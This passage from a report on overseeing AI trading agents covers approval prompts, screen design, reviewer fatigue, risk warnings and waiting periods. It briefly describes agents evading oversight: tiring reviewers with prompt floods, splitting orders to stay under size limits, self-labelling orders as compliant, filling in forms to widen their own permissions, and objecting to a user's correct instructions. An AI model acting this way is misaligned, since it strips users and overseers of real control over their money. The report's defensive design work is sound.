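In Yan's study, the AI model correctly sent all seven overreach actions to every participant for approval, but participants approved 46% of them. If a broker's software is sure that an order breaks the mandate, it should reject the order instead of asking the user.

### When asking more often makes things worse

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how extra approval prompts could make a user less safe. In this model, a reviewer catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity. After that, each review lowers her chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. If her capacity is 25 reviews, she has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th prompt and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

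Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, using an AI model to score each action's risk. When this reviewer had to review every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the system asked only about the 64% of actions with the highest scores, 42% got through. Some dangerous actions then went unreviewed, but the reviewer was more alert for the rest.

This result depends on the assumed fatigue, as Turan acknowledges, and no real reviewers took part. A broker also shouldn't copy the 64%, because the best share of orders to ask about could be much lower. About two-thirds of the test actions needed approval or a block, whereas most retail orders will presumably be sound. The model also includes no time for the reviewer to recover, although someone who gets three prompts a day may be fresh for each of them.

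The model's assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is also optimistic. If trading users resembled Anthropic's testers, fewer prompts might raise their catch rate from about 5% to 17%, still leaving most faulty orders undetected. Much of the protection would have to come from limits that don't depend on the user's attention.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to tire the reviewer out. When the system asked for approval of 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless ones gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it asked for approval of 26%, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100. A trading agent could accidentally tire its user out in the same way by asking about dozens of tiny purchases before proposing a large one.

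### Which retail orders to ask about

The scheme below applies this evidence to a $2,000 agentic account. It is an inference that nobody has tested on investors, and the dollar amounts are only illustrations.

| Order | What the broker does |
|---|---|
| Breaks a limit, for example by using a forbidden asset or exceeding the turnover cap | Rejects it, with no prompt for an exception |
| First purchase of an asset | Asks |
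| Takes the agent's purchases above $200 in a day, or one holding above $400 | Asks |
| Opens or enlarges a leveraged position | Asks, however small the order |
| Would be expensive to reverse, as with a thinly traded stock | Asks |
| Sells more than half of the account's investments within a week | Asks |
| Carries out a stop-loss that the user has already approved | Lets it through and notifies her |
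| Any other order within the limits | Lets it through and notifies her |

The broker should add up orders over time when it applies the size rule. Otherwise an agent could spend $400 in eight orders of $50 without triggering a prompt. With a running total, the agent that buys more of a stock after every 2% fall would have to ask for approval once the holding became large, even though each purchase was small.

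Requiring approval only for larger orders lets some small mistakes through. Suppose 1,000 orders include five faulty ones, three that would cost the user $200 each and two that would cost her $5 each. If she has to approve all 1,000 and catches 15% of the faults, she saves about $92 on average. If she has to approve only 100 orders, including the three expensive faults, she has to catch just over 15% of those faults to save as much, while reviewing a tenth as many orders. But if one of the expensive faults isn't among the 100, she has to catch 23% of the other expensive ones to save the same amount. The benefit therefore depends on how well the app's rules select the orders that could lose her the most money.

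Leverage should have its own rule, and the size rule should count the whole leveraged position, because the amount paid understates the risk. Liquidations caused most of the losses in DX Research Group's play-money fleet. Many users would do better to forbid leverage altogether, since Yan's results suggest that an "ask" rule may not stop them from using it.

Whether an order counts as new should depend on more than the asset. If the user switches to a different model or edits her mandate, the app could ask her to approve the next few orders, even for familiar stocks. These prompts might have alerted the DX user whose agent kept trading under a strategy she had deleted.

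How easily a trade can be reversed depends partly on what it costs to undo. Buying $100 of shares in a large company and selling them soon after usually costs a few cents, plus or minus any change in the price. Doing the same with a token that carries a 2.3% fee on every swap costs about $4.50. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts or discards them, and that asks beforehand about accesses nobody can undo, such as reading a password file. On 112 routine tasks, it matched the usual success rate with fewer interruptions. A broker can similarly hold orders before they go out, though it can't hold back a completed trade. An agent that rebalances weekly could collect its orders into a single plan, which users might examine more carefully than ten separate prompts. But a bad order could be harder to spot in a long list, so the plan should separately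 show any order that would have needed its own prompt.

Sales need different treatment because waiting can lose the user money. If she is asleep when a stock falls to her approved stop-loss, the order should go ahead. But the agent should ask before selling most of the account. Wang's simulated agents sold heavily in the 2020 crash and missed most of the recovery, and a prompt would at least give the user a chance to object. Purchase requests that she doesn't answer should expire, since the price may be quite different by the time she sees them.

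Approving every trade, as Robinhood's default requires, is still a sensible way to start, because at first every order is new. After a few weeks, the app could offer these rules as an alternative to turning approvals off completely. Yan suggests that an interface could also learn from repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A proposed rule should therefore be small and specific, such as allowing purchases of up to $50 a week in one index fund, and should expire after a few months unless the user renews it.

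Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. When a user refuses an order to buy an airline's stock, the app could ask whether she objects to this order or to all airline stocks. If she objects to all of them, the broker can add them to the list of forbidden assets so that the agent doesn't propose another one the next morning.

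## What an approval screen should show

Choosing the right orders to ask the user about helps only if she can tell from the screen that something is wrong. Often she can't, because the fault lies outside the order.

Suppose a user has $2,000 in an agentic account and has told the agent to keep no more than 30% of it, or $600, in chip companies. Over two weeks, the agent buys $180, $190 and $170 of stock in three chipmakers. It then proposes buying $150 of stock in a fourth company, which makes the machines that chip factories use. The approval prompt shows a well-known company and an amount below her cap on single orders, just as the three earlier prompts did. But if prices haven't moved, this purchase would bring her chip holdings to $690, or 34.5% of the account.

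The broker's server could reject the order if it stored her limit as a number and counted the fourth company as a chip company. If she only typed the limit into a chat, or if the broker classifies makers of factory machines as industrial equipment companies, nothing blocks the order and she has to catch it herself. This could easily happen with Robinhood's sample request for an AI supply-chain portfolio, because the agent would buy shares in many related companies, one company at a time.

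An agent can complete a forbidden workflow with a step that is permitted on its own. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call this a cumulative authorization failure. In their office example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the last step gives her no reason to refuse. Coding agents have a related problem: in 31 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

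Ordinary order confirmations leave out the same kind of information. SnapTrade's *Order Impact and Confirmation*, a guide from a company that connects apps to brokerage accounts, lists what an app should show before sending an order, including the account, the security, the quantity, the order type, any price limit, and the estimated fees and effect on cash. That may be enough for someone who picked the stock herself, since she knows why she wants it and roughly what else she owns. Someone reviewing an agent's order also needs to see what she told the agent and how the order would change her mix of investments, but the list includes neither.

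### Four screens compared

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of an approval screen matters. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media, and each reviewed 12 actions proposed by an agent that handled email, cloud documents or purchasing. Six of the actions were legitimate and six broke a restriction that the agent's user had set.

Each volunteer used one of four screens. The plain prompt gave a short description of the action. Another screen added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The log screen also showed the user's original instruction and everything the agent had done so far, in chronological order. The consequence screen contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps. It also had a sentence above the buttons describing their combined effect. In the invoice example, this sentence stated that the attachment was built from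 raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The volunteer had to judge whether that broke the instruction.

| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

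Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The unsafe approval rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the plain prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the consequence screen. The second drop is a difference of ten decisions out of 120 between two groups of 20 people. After adjusting for the type of task and similar differences, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 points, but the data are compatible with a range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The consequence screen may therefore be no safer than the log. People decided about five seconds faster with it, though the true difference could be close to zero.

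There is also some reason to doubt that linking the steps caused the improvement. If it did, the consequence screen should have helped most with violations that only the history reveals. Compared with the log, it reduced unsafe approvals of these from 29 to 22 out of 80 (about nine percentage points), but it helped almost as much with violations visible in the action itself, where approvals fell from 10 to 7 out of 40 (7.5 points). When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 out of 30 with each screen. These groups are too small to settle the matter, but a single sentence may not be enough when the chain is long. An investor could face such a chain when the agent buys a technology fund that itself holds chipmakers.

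The log screen added both the user's instruction and the agent's history, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the benefit came from the instruction alone. But the instruction takes only one line to display, so a broker could reasonably add it to the approval screen without waiting for a study that tests it separately.

### What the rates would mean for 100 orders

Suppose an agent proposes 100 orders, five of them faulty, and the user behaves as these volunteers did. With the plain prompt, she accepts about 2.8 of the faulty orders and refuses about 8 of the 95 sound ones. With the consequence screen, she accepts about 1.2 faulty orders and refuses about 13 sound ones. At the median review times, checking all 100 orders takes her 27 minutes with the plain prompt and 55 with the consequence screen.

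She spends an extra 28 minutes to stop about one and a half more faulty orders, and also turns down five or six more orders that she should have accepted. Refusing a sound purchase usually costs little, because the money stays in cash and the agent can propose the purchase again. Refusing a sound sale in a falling market could cost more than the faulty order she was trying to avoid. But the rise in refusals may be due to chance, since the groups using these two screens differed by only seven refusals out of 120 legitimate actions.

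The result also depends heavily on how often the agent makes mistakes. If only one order in 200 is faulty, the detailed screen stops about one additional fault per 650 orders, and users spend about three extra hours reading to review those orders. A broker should therefore reserve the detailed screen for the few orders that could do serious damage.

### Why investors may do worse

Half the actions in the experiment were unsafe, which the volunteers could notice after a few trials. People search harder when they expect to find something. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare. In one experiment, they missed more than half the targets when only 10% of the images contained one. An investor whose agent is nearly always right would probably accept more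 than 1.2 of the five faulty orders and refuse fewer than 13 of the sound ones.

Faults in trading may also be harder to recognise. A reviewer who knows what is in a file can tell fairly easily whether it breaks a rule like "summary totals only", but even a complete screen can't show whether a 34% holding breaks an instruction to stay "fairly cautious". On the other hand, the volunteers, like Anthropic's testers, had nothing of their own at stake. The percentages probably don't carry over to trading, but the direction of the main result probably does, because nobody can catch a broken sector limit on a screen that shows neither the limit nor the sector.

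### Clearer screens and false confidence

A better screen can also make people more confident in their wrong judgments. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that answers questions. In their final experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They checked half of the answers with the standard log of text and screenshots, and the rest with a redesigned version that listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, marking each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted.

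People judged 73% of the answers correctly with the standard log and 77% with the new design, a difference of two answers out of 48. They spotted wrong answers about 40 seconds faster with the new design, but they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong one, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The study had only 12 participants, so these figures are rough and the gain in accuracy could be due to chance.

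The green check marks may be part of the reason. The researchers filled in the list from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the screen showed a check mark. A trading app would make the same mistake if it let the agent label its own order "within your mandate".

Participants also tended to accept wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable. In an earlier experiment by the same team, participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when a flowchart showed the agent's process, compared with 65% when the screen listed requirements and assumptions. The two designs were tested with different questions, so the gap may not be due to design alone. But Mitchell and colleagues review other research with similar findings, in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs that an answer was accurate. Language models write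 fluently whether or not they are right, and an agent can produce three persuasive sentences for buying almost any stock.

A successful automatic check can be just as misleading. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code that still passed the app's checks. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, but they handed in 43 of 71 such programs with the fault still there. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. When the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem, they readily found it.

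Robinhood's description of its order-review tool does not suggest that the tool compares orders with the user's mandate. If the tool returned no warnings for the fourth chip purchase, a user could easily take that as approval of the whole order, much as the programmers relied on the checks. To fix this, the check would have to include the comparison and show a breach of the sector limit as a failure.

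The more skilled programmers found more of the hidden faults. Advanced participants fixed 57% and beginners 17%, although one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A user who has traded through an agent for a year may therefore be no better at spotting a bad order unless she has also learned about investing.

Explaining a recommendation may not make customers more willing to accept it. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a randomised trial with real clients of a French robo-adviser. Some clients saw graphs of what had determined their recommended level of risk, and the others saw the usual screen. The graphs did not produce the rise in acceptance that earlier research had led people to expect. Higher acceptance would in any case be an improvement only when the recommendation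 was good.

### Making people think before they see the advice

An approval screen can also have the user form her own view before it shows her the agent's. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. According to the summary in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that people who had to decide before seeing an AI's recommendation relied less on bad advice, but they preferred and trusted designs without this requirement.

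*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers some further support. On 122 difficult questions, showing people the AI's two most likely answers made them much more accurate when the AI was right, but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. People who instead answered parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers did not show this imbalance.

The kind of question an approval screen asks matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and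 did not increase mental effort. Asking both sets brought no further benefit and may have been worse. Yet participants thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, so a broker that chose its questions by customer rating would probably choose the less effective ones.

For the chip order, the app could ask "How much of this account do you want in chip companies?" before it shows the proposal. A user who answers 30% and then sees 34.5% in the proposal would notice a conflict she might otherwise have missed. Nobody has tested this question on investors, and it would soon become tiresome if it appeared with every order. It would fit best when the agent first invests in a sector, and the app could save the answer as a limit.

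### A screen for one stock order

The table below shows a possible approval screen for the fourth chip purchase. It builds on the designs above, but it is untested and the prices are invented.

| Part of the screen | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Her instruction | "No more than 30% in chip companies", written on 3 November. The agent did not count makers of chip-factory machines. |
| The exact order | Buy 3 shares at no more than $50 each, at most $150 in total. Expires at 4 p.m. today. |
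| Effect on the portfolio | Chip companies and their suppliers rise from 27% to 34.5%, in four holdings of $180, $190, $170 and $150. Accounts at other brokers are not included. |
| Cost | No commission. Selling again at once would lose about 15 cents to the gap between buying and selling prices. |
| Worst case | This order can lose $150. If all four companies fell by 40%, the account would lose $276. |
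| Changes since the proposal | The price has risen from $48.50 to $49.80 since 10:05. The agent has made no other trades. |

The screen should show the instruction in the user's own words, with a link to the rest of the mandate in case the app has picked the wrong line. Hossain and colleagues also built software to produce their consequence statements and tested it with parts removed. When it could no longer compare an action with the user's restriction, it detected 38% of the cumulative violations instead of 86%, and its false alerts rose from 4% to 12.5%. A general warning that chip stocks are volatile would be a weak substitute for the user's instruction because it also leaves out that comparison.

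The table shows the agent's interpretation beside the instruction, and in this case the mistake is in the interpretation. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies particularly valued the lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. For example, when the agent couldn't find an aquarium's youth ticket price, it often estimated one, and only half of the people affected noticed. A trading agent should report when it can't find a company's latest earnings. A model's account of its reasoning may not match how it arrived at the order, so the figures in the rest of the table should not depend on that account.

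The order details should come from the broker's records. In the previews Robinhood promised in May, the agent describes the order, so the description comes from the same model that may have misunderstood the request. The broker also has to limit the approval to the order shown. If the agent changes the quantity after the user taps "approve", the server should cancel the approval and ask the user again.

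Brokers already calculate part of a trade's effect on the account. The order preview from Interactive Brokers, a large US broker, shows the change in margin requirements, and Public's *preflight_order* tool returns the effect on buying power. These figures show whether the customer can afford the trade, but not whether it leaves her with too much in one sector. Adding sector shares is feasible. The system described in *An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (2026) shows the target share of each holding next to its recommendation, along with the mandate behind it. The Canadian regulator CIRO, which oversees investment dealers, listed concentrated high-risk transactions among the priorities of a recent project on helping retail investors make decisions.

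The consequence screen in the experiment didn't flag rule violations, because that would have given its users information that the log's users lacked. A real app doesn't have this constraint and should add "above your 30% limit" when an order exceeds it. But it should show the percentage for every order, rather than a green check mark for those within the limit, because the percentage might be wrong or incomplete and a check mark would hide that. When part of the record was missing, Hossain and colleagues' software detected only 64% of cumulative violations. A broker's records are similarly incomplete if the customer owns chip shares elsewhere, so the sketch mentions other accounts.

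SnapTrade advises apps to label the source of each cost estimate and never to show an unknown fee as $0.00. For sales, the screen should also show the tax, which can be far larger than the trading cost. If a user bought shares for $300 and the agent sells them for $500, she owes $48 at a 24% tax rate on the gain. Showing the worst case matters most for trades that involve options or borrowed money. Robinhood has labels for leveraged and unusually volatile assets, but customers who trade with its Auto-send setting don't see them. An agent's approval screen should always include these labels.

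The last row covers more than the price because, by the time the user opens the request, another order may have gone through or she may have edited her mandate. The app should recalculate everything when she opens the screen and move any important change to the top.

The agent's argument for buying the stock isn't in the table. Leaving it out altogether would hide some faults, such as a purchase based on a misread headline. A reasonable compromise is to link to the article the agent relied on, with its date, and show the argument only if the user taps for it, which also saves space on a phone. The portfolio effect should stay directly above the buttons, where Hossain and colleagues placed their consequence statement. The user can open the details of the other rows if she needs them.

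She may also want to change the trade instead of approving or rejecting it. Four of the 12 people in the first Magentic-UI study asked for a way to suggest an alternative when the agent requested permission. The app could offer to buy one share instead of three, which would bring her chip holdings to at most $590, just under her limit.

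## Warnings, tests and waiting periods

A user decides to let an agent trade for her before she sees an approval screen, and that decision is larger than approving any single trade. Brokers can add a warning, a test or a waiting period before she makes it, raises the agent's limits or turns approvals off. So far they rely mostly on written notices.

In a May 2026 notice about outside agents, Robinhood warns that they can misinterpret instructions, act on incomplete or outdated information and behave in unexpected ways. Under the notice, the customer also assumes all risk for the agent's orders and must make sure that it is working as intended. Robinhood accepts no responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions.

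One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a sentence would change if the agent were better. A broker could delete the warning that agents may act on outdated information if it fixed that problem, and until then a customer who reads the warning might forbid her agent to trade on news. "You assume all risk" applies equally to an excellent agent and a terrible one. It may persuade a careful customer to transfer less money, but it gives her no information about how likely a loss is or how to prevent one.

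Robinhood also states that it doesn't control, supervise or audit outside agents. This statement protects the company, but it also helps customers, since many would assume that a broker has checked the agents it lets in. Few customers will find it, though. Robinhood promises "built-in safety controls" in the opening lines of its announcement and leaves the statement about supervision to the disclosures at the end.

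Other brokers' terms are similar, according to Finder. Webull provides its tools "as is" and makes the customer solely responsible for verifying all order details before execution. Public leaves it to the customer to decide whether a strategy suits her and to verify her instructions before she activates an agent. A customer can verify an order only if she sees it first, so wording like Webull's makes sense when the app asks her to confirm each order, but would mean very little for an agent that trades while she sleeps.

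### Loss percentages and plainer warnings

UK rules on contracts for difference (CFDs) show what a more informative notice might contain. A CFD is a bet on the price of an asset that the customer doesn't own, usually with leverage. The FCA requires firms that sell leveraged CFDs to state what percentage of their own retail accounts lose money. One such warning, quoted in *Trading is a losing game*, gives a figure of 89%. The percentage differs between firms, so customers can use it to compare them.

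Firms don't always display these warnings properly. *Trading is a losing game* audited the 14 most popular CFD apps in the UK and found that 31.6% of the risk warnings in their demo modes fell short of the regulator's standards. The audit didn't examine customers' trades, so it can't show whether a figure like 89% deters anyone from trading.

A broker could calculate a similar figure for agentic accounts. For DX Terminal Pro, the cryptocurrency fleet in which 16% of accounts made a profit, the warning would have read "84% of accounts did not make money". If the accounts held ordinary shares, this kind of figure would mislead people in a good year, because nearly every account gains when the market rises by 20%. A more useful warning would give the percentage of agentic accounts that earned less than an index fund over the same period.

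Plainer wording helps people understand risk. Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments*, cite a survey for the FCA in which 45% of new self-directed investors didn't realise that losing some money was a risk of investing. They tested alternatives to the usual small-print warning, "your capital is at risk". The new warnings said in bold type on a red background that people could lose everything, and linked to a short explanation. In a trial with 6,618 people, every new version improved understanding of a fictional crowdfunding product. Some versions stressed losses and others mentioned that few people buy such products, but none clearly outperformed the rest, so making a warning clear and visible probably helps more than choosing a particular psychological message. In *Choosing wisely*, the FCA's researchers had also found that a new warning improved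 understanding of the risks of mini-bonds.

These experiments measured what people understood about imaginary investments. Rules that restrict the product itself provide better evidence about real losses. In March 2021, Australia's regulator restricted contracts for difference (CFDs), including features and sales practices that increased customers' losses. Retail losses then fell by 91%, from $372 million to $33 million a quarter, according to the regulator's figures in CHOICE's *Investing in shares*. These figures only compare losses before and after the restrictions, and calmer markets or customers leaving for foreign firms could explain some of the fall.

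The FCA says its limits on leverage and losses, which protect even customers who never read the warning, stop nearly 400,000 people a year from risking more than their original stake in CFDs. Lewis Silkin's *FCA issues warnings to consumers and investors about contracts for differences* (2025) reports the value of this protection as £267 million to £451 million, or very roughly £700 to £1,100 a person.

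Another form of disclosure is to explain how an AI system reaches its decisions, but little evidence suggests that this helps people spot errors. A short explanation made no detectable difference to how closely South Korean employees followed AI advice. A flowchart of a web agent's steps seemed to help people less than a list of requirements and assumptions. An explanation given at setup also comes before the agent has made any mistakes for the user to find.

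### Tick boxes, typed answers and personal warnings

Many apps ask customers to tick a box to confirm they understand the risks. In *Pausing, reading, and reflecting*, Farghly, Hayes and colleagues (2022) tested whether this improves understanding. They asked 4,008 people to imagine investing £200 through a mock crowdfunding site, then gave them six questions about the risks. People who saw the ordinary page answered a little over half correctly. A short question-and-answer summary of the risks raised this by 8.3 percentage points.

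Some participants saw the same summary with two tick boxes. Others had to type the amount they were prepared to lose and a statement that they understood they had no protection if the investment failed. Neither group understood significantly more than people who saw the summary alone. The tick boxes may have done some harm, because significantly fewer people in that group opened the link to further information. Perhaps ticking a box made them feel they had dealt with the risks.

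A personalised warning worked better. After typing their answers, people in this group saw a pop-up that addressed them by name and had a large button linking to the further information. They scored 14.1 points higher on the questions than people who saw the ordinary page, and about 59% of them opened the information, compared with 12% of those who saw the ordinary page. Farghly and colleagues attribute nearly all of the pop-up's advantage to the button, though people who press such a button may be more attentive anyway. The pop-up appeared after participants had entered their investment, so the trial doesn't show that it would have changed their decision.

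In another FCA trial, people had to fill in a form to give up a protection, a decision much closer to turning approvals off. UK firms can't promote certain high-risk investments to ordinary customers, but customers can declare themselves wealthy or experienced enough to see the offers. Gilchrist, Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *To certify or not to certify*, gave 8,094 people a small sum of money and told them that only those who made this declaration could invest it, for a possible gain of up to ten times the stake. With the standard form, about 52% declared that they met the criteria, compared with 16% who met them in a separate survey of similar people.

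Adding yes/no boxes for each criterion reduced the share of people certifying themselves by 5.2 points. When people also had to type in evidence, such as their income, the total reduction was 18.8 points. Adding simpler text, then a 15-second delay, then an extra page about risks brought no further reduction. Even with the best version, at least 33% of people still certified themselves, twice the share who should have qualified.

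Part of the 18.8-point gap comes from people who dropped out. Gilchrist and colleagues counted them as not certifying, which is reasonable if leaving the form means not investing. About 77% of those asked for evidence finished the experiment, compared with 92.5% of those given the standard form. Among people who finished, roughly 44% of those asked for evidence certified, compared with 57% of those given the standard form, so the gap shrinks to 13 points. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the people who left met the criteria.

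Others seem to have made up an income to get through the form, which rejected incomes that were too low for the chosen category. When everyone reported their income again at the end of the experiment, about 6.5% of people in the groups that had to give evidence reported earning more than £72,000, compared with 4.1% in the control group. Gilchrist and colleagues suspect that some people stuck to the income they had invented.

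The trial also found that a frightening label can fail to deter people. When the researchers renamed the "high net worth" category "no protection", the share of people who certified rose by 3.7 percentage points. They suggest that the new name made it harder for people to tell that they didn't belong in the category. A broker that renamed trading without approvals "unprotected mode" might also see more people choose it.

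Typed answers seem more useful when the app can compare them with what the agent is allowed to do. Before a customer turns approvals off, the app could ask how much she would let the agent lose before she next checks the account. If she types $200, but the agent can put all $2,000 into one stock that afternoon, the app can show her the mismatch and offer a tighter limit. Nobody has tested this on investors, but her answer could at least lead to a change in the agent's permissions, which typing "I understand" does not.

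All these designs depend on the customer doing the typing. But some agents can operate a web browser, and a customer who finds the form tedious might ask one to fill it in. The broker should therefore accept changes to an agent's powers only through a channel the agent can't use, such as the phone app with a fingerprint check.

### Knowledge tests

UK firms that sell cryptocurrency have to test whether a customer understands the risks before they process her order. Firms can design the test themselves, and the FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) found that the tests varied in quality across a sample of firms. Some firms listed the right answer among absurd ones. In one test, the right answer was always much longer than the others, and in another, "all of the above" was correct every time it appeared. Some firms gave customers points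 for claiming to know a lot.

Such flaws can make a test almost worthless. On a ten-question test with three possible answers per question and a pass mark of seven, someone who guesses every answer has about a 2% chance of passing. If five questions make the right answer obvious, she needs to guess only two of the other five correctly, and her chance rises to 54%. Allowing a second attempt raises it to 79%.

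Most firms also let customers pass with some wrong answers, regardless of which questions they missed. A customer could therefore pass without understanding that she might lose all her money. The FCA recommends that each version of the test cover every important topic, offer at least three plausible answers to each question, and include key questions that a customer must answer correctly. One firm had a separate test for each of two types of asset. After two failures in a row, the customer has to wait at least 24 hours before trying again, and some firms eventually bar her permanently.

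A test for agent users could draw its questions from the customer's own mandate. If her mandate is to buy $100 of a stock after every 2% fall, one question could be how much of her $1,000 might end up in that company, and the right answer is all of it. Another could be what happens to the shares the agent has bought when she disconnects it, since a customer who wrongly believes that disconnecting sells everything will misjudge how well it protects her. The broker could also use wrong answers to identify which parts of its setup screen to rewrite.

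The FCA considers it poor practice to teach customers through the test, because the firm then can't tell what they knew beforehand. This makes sense when the test decides whether someone should buy cryptocurrency at all. With an agent, whether the customer has the knowledge when trading starts matters more than where it came from, so the app could explain a wrong answer and ask a different question on the same point the next day. The FCA's review doesn't report whether customers who passed made better decisions afterwards, and a person can know exactly what an agent may do and still approve its orders without reading them.

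### The 24-hour wait

When a new customer asks a UK crypto firm to show her an offer she could act on, the firm also has to wait at least 24 hours before showing it to her. Then it has to ask whether she wants to continue or leave, with both options equally prominent.

Every firm in the FCA's sample applied the waiting period, but several weakened it. Some didn't explain what it was for, or mentioned it only when the customer was well into the process. Several didn't offer a clear choice to leave at the end, or made leaving the less prominent option. Others let customers deposit money while they waited without explaining the fee for withdrawing it. A customer who would lose part of a £500 deposit by leaving has a financial reason to stay, which undermines the wait's purpose of letting them reconsider.

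IFA Magazine's *FCA finds two-thirds of young investors take less than 24 hours* reports that most young investors make an investment decision within a day, so a one-day wait is longer than many people take to decide. That doesn't show that they would decide differently if they had to wait, and many might come back the next morning and press "continue". The FCA's review contains no figures on how many customers left during the wait or how the others traded afterwards. The failure of the 15-second delay is also weak evidence about longer waits, because 15 seconds is long enough to be annoying but too short to look anything up or talk to anyone.

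With an agent, the customer could spend the wait on a read-only trial and see what orders it proposes. One day is short for this, since an agent that proposes five orders a week would show her only one. A week would give her a better idea, though more people would probably give up. The wait would also cost little. If shares return 8% a year, keeping $2,000 out of the market costs about 60 cents on average for one trading day and about $3 for a week.

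### Ontario's 2026 experiment

In March 2026, the Ontario Securities Commission (2026) published *Gamification and Retail Investing: Positive Use Cases and Mitigation Techniques*. Its experiment tested whether gamification techniques could encourage the good habit of spreading money across different investments. Despite the report's title, the experiment didn't test ways to protect people from gamification.

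More than 4,000 Canadians invested an imaginary $10,000 in eight stocks through an app that used one of four techniques. It showed people a live diversification score out of 100, set them a diversification goal and tracked their progress, ranked their score against other users' scores, or gave them badges for reaching certain levels. All four techniques raised diversification modestly, by 3.5% to 4.5%. If these are relative changes in the score, a portfolio that would have scored 60 would score between 62 and 63.

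The similar results suggest that the choice between a badge and a leaderboard hardly matters. With either one, people could tell that the app was designed to encourage diversification, and that may have been enough. GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca's *Can gamification help investors* also mentions the commission's earlier trial, in which points increased trading by almost 40%. The two outcomes aren't directly comparable, but getting people to trade more looks easier than getting them to diversify.

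A diversification score could be useful when someone sets up an agent, because the app could calculate it for the portfolio her mandate is likely to produce. It would be less useful as a target for the agent. If the score mainly counted holdings, the agent could raise it by buying shares in eight chipmakers, and it might trade more often to keep their weights even.

The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) report's material on safeguards comes from a review of existing research and practice, according to BLG's *OSC's Latest Report On Gamification* (2026). Investment Executive's *Gamification that's good for investors* quotes the report as saying the review "found promise" in investor education, better disclosure and added friction, such as a confirmation step before high-risk trades. The commission recommends more research on all of these. Its report is a reason to try a confirmation step,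 but it doesn't estimate how many bad trades one would prevent.

The FCA's researchers mention one real-world test in which friction changed later behaviour. Gilchrist and colleagues cite preliminary findings from 2012 by Soman, Cheema and Chan, who reported that bank customers could ask for a warning on their phones once their card spending passed a certain amount. Customers had to dismiss the warning before spending more, and they spent less as a result. When an AI agent does the spending, a warning like this would work only if the agent had to stop until the user responded.

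### When the model objects

Sometimes the friction comes from the agent. In July 2026, Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said that models sometimes "fight you" over trades. A user who tells her agent to put her whole account into one small company might get a response saying that this is a bad idea and asking her to reconsider.

An objection like this has an advantage over a standard warning because it can refer to the particular trade. "This would put 90% of your account in a company that has lost money for three years" is harder to ignore than "your capital is at risk". The objection also appears only when the model detects a problem, so users may take longer to start ignoring it.

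A broker can't count on a model to question a user's decisions. DX Research Group found that models often changed their trading choices when given the same situation again, and models' objections may be just as inconsistent. A user who dislikes being questioned can also rephrase the request, add "don't question my decisions" to her mandate or choose a model that complies more readily. If customers prefer agreeable models, brokers and AI companies will have a commercial reason to offer them.

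Objections also mostly concern the user's mistakes. If the agent has misread a headline, it will not object to the order it bases on that headline. Finder describes an experiment from December 2025 in which an agent wrongly believed it still held a position it had already sold. Such an agent would have no reason to object to its own next trade and might well object to a correct instruction from the user.

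For these reasons, an objection from the agent should supplement the broker's limits. The app could record the objection and show it again if the user later raises the limit involved. The user must also be able to override the model when she wants to reduce her risk. Although an objection may help her when she plans to buy one volatile stock, an objection when she wants to sell keeps her in a position she has decided to leave. The app should therefore have sell and stop buttons that work without the model.

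### What friction costs

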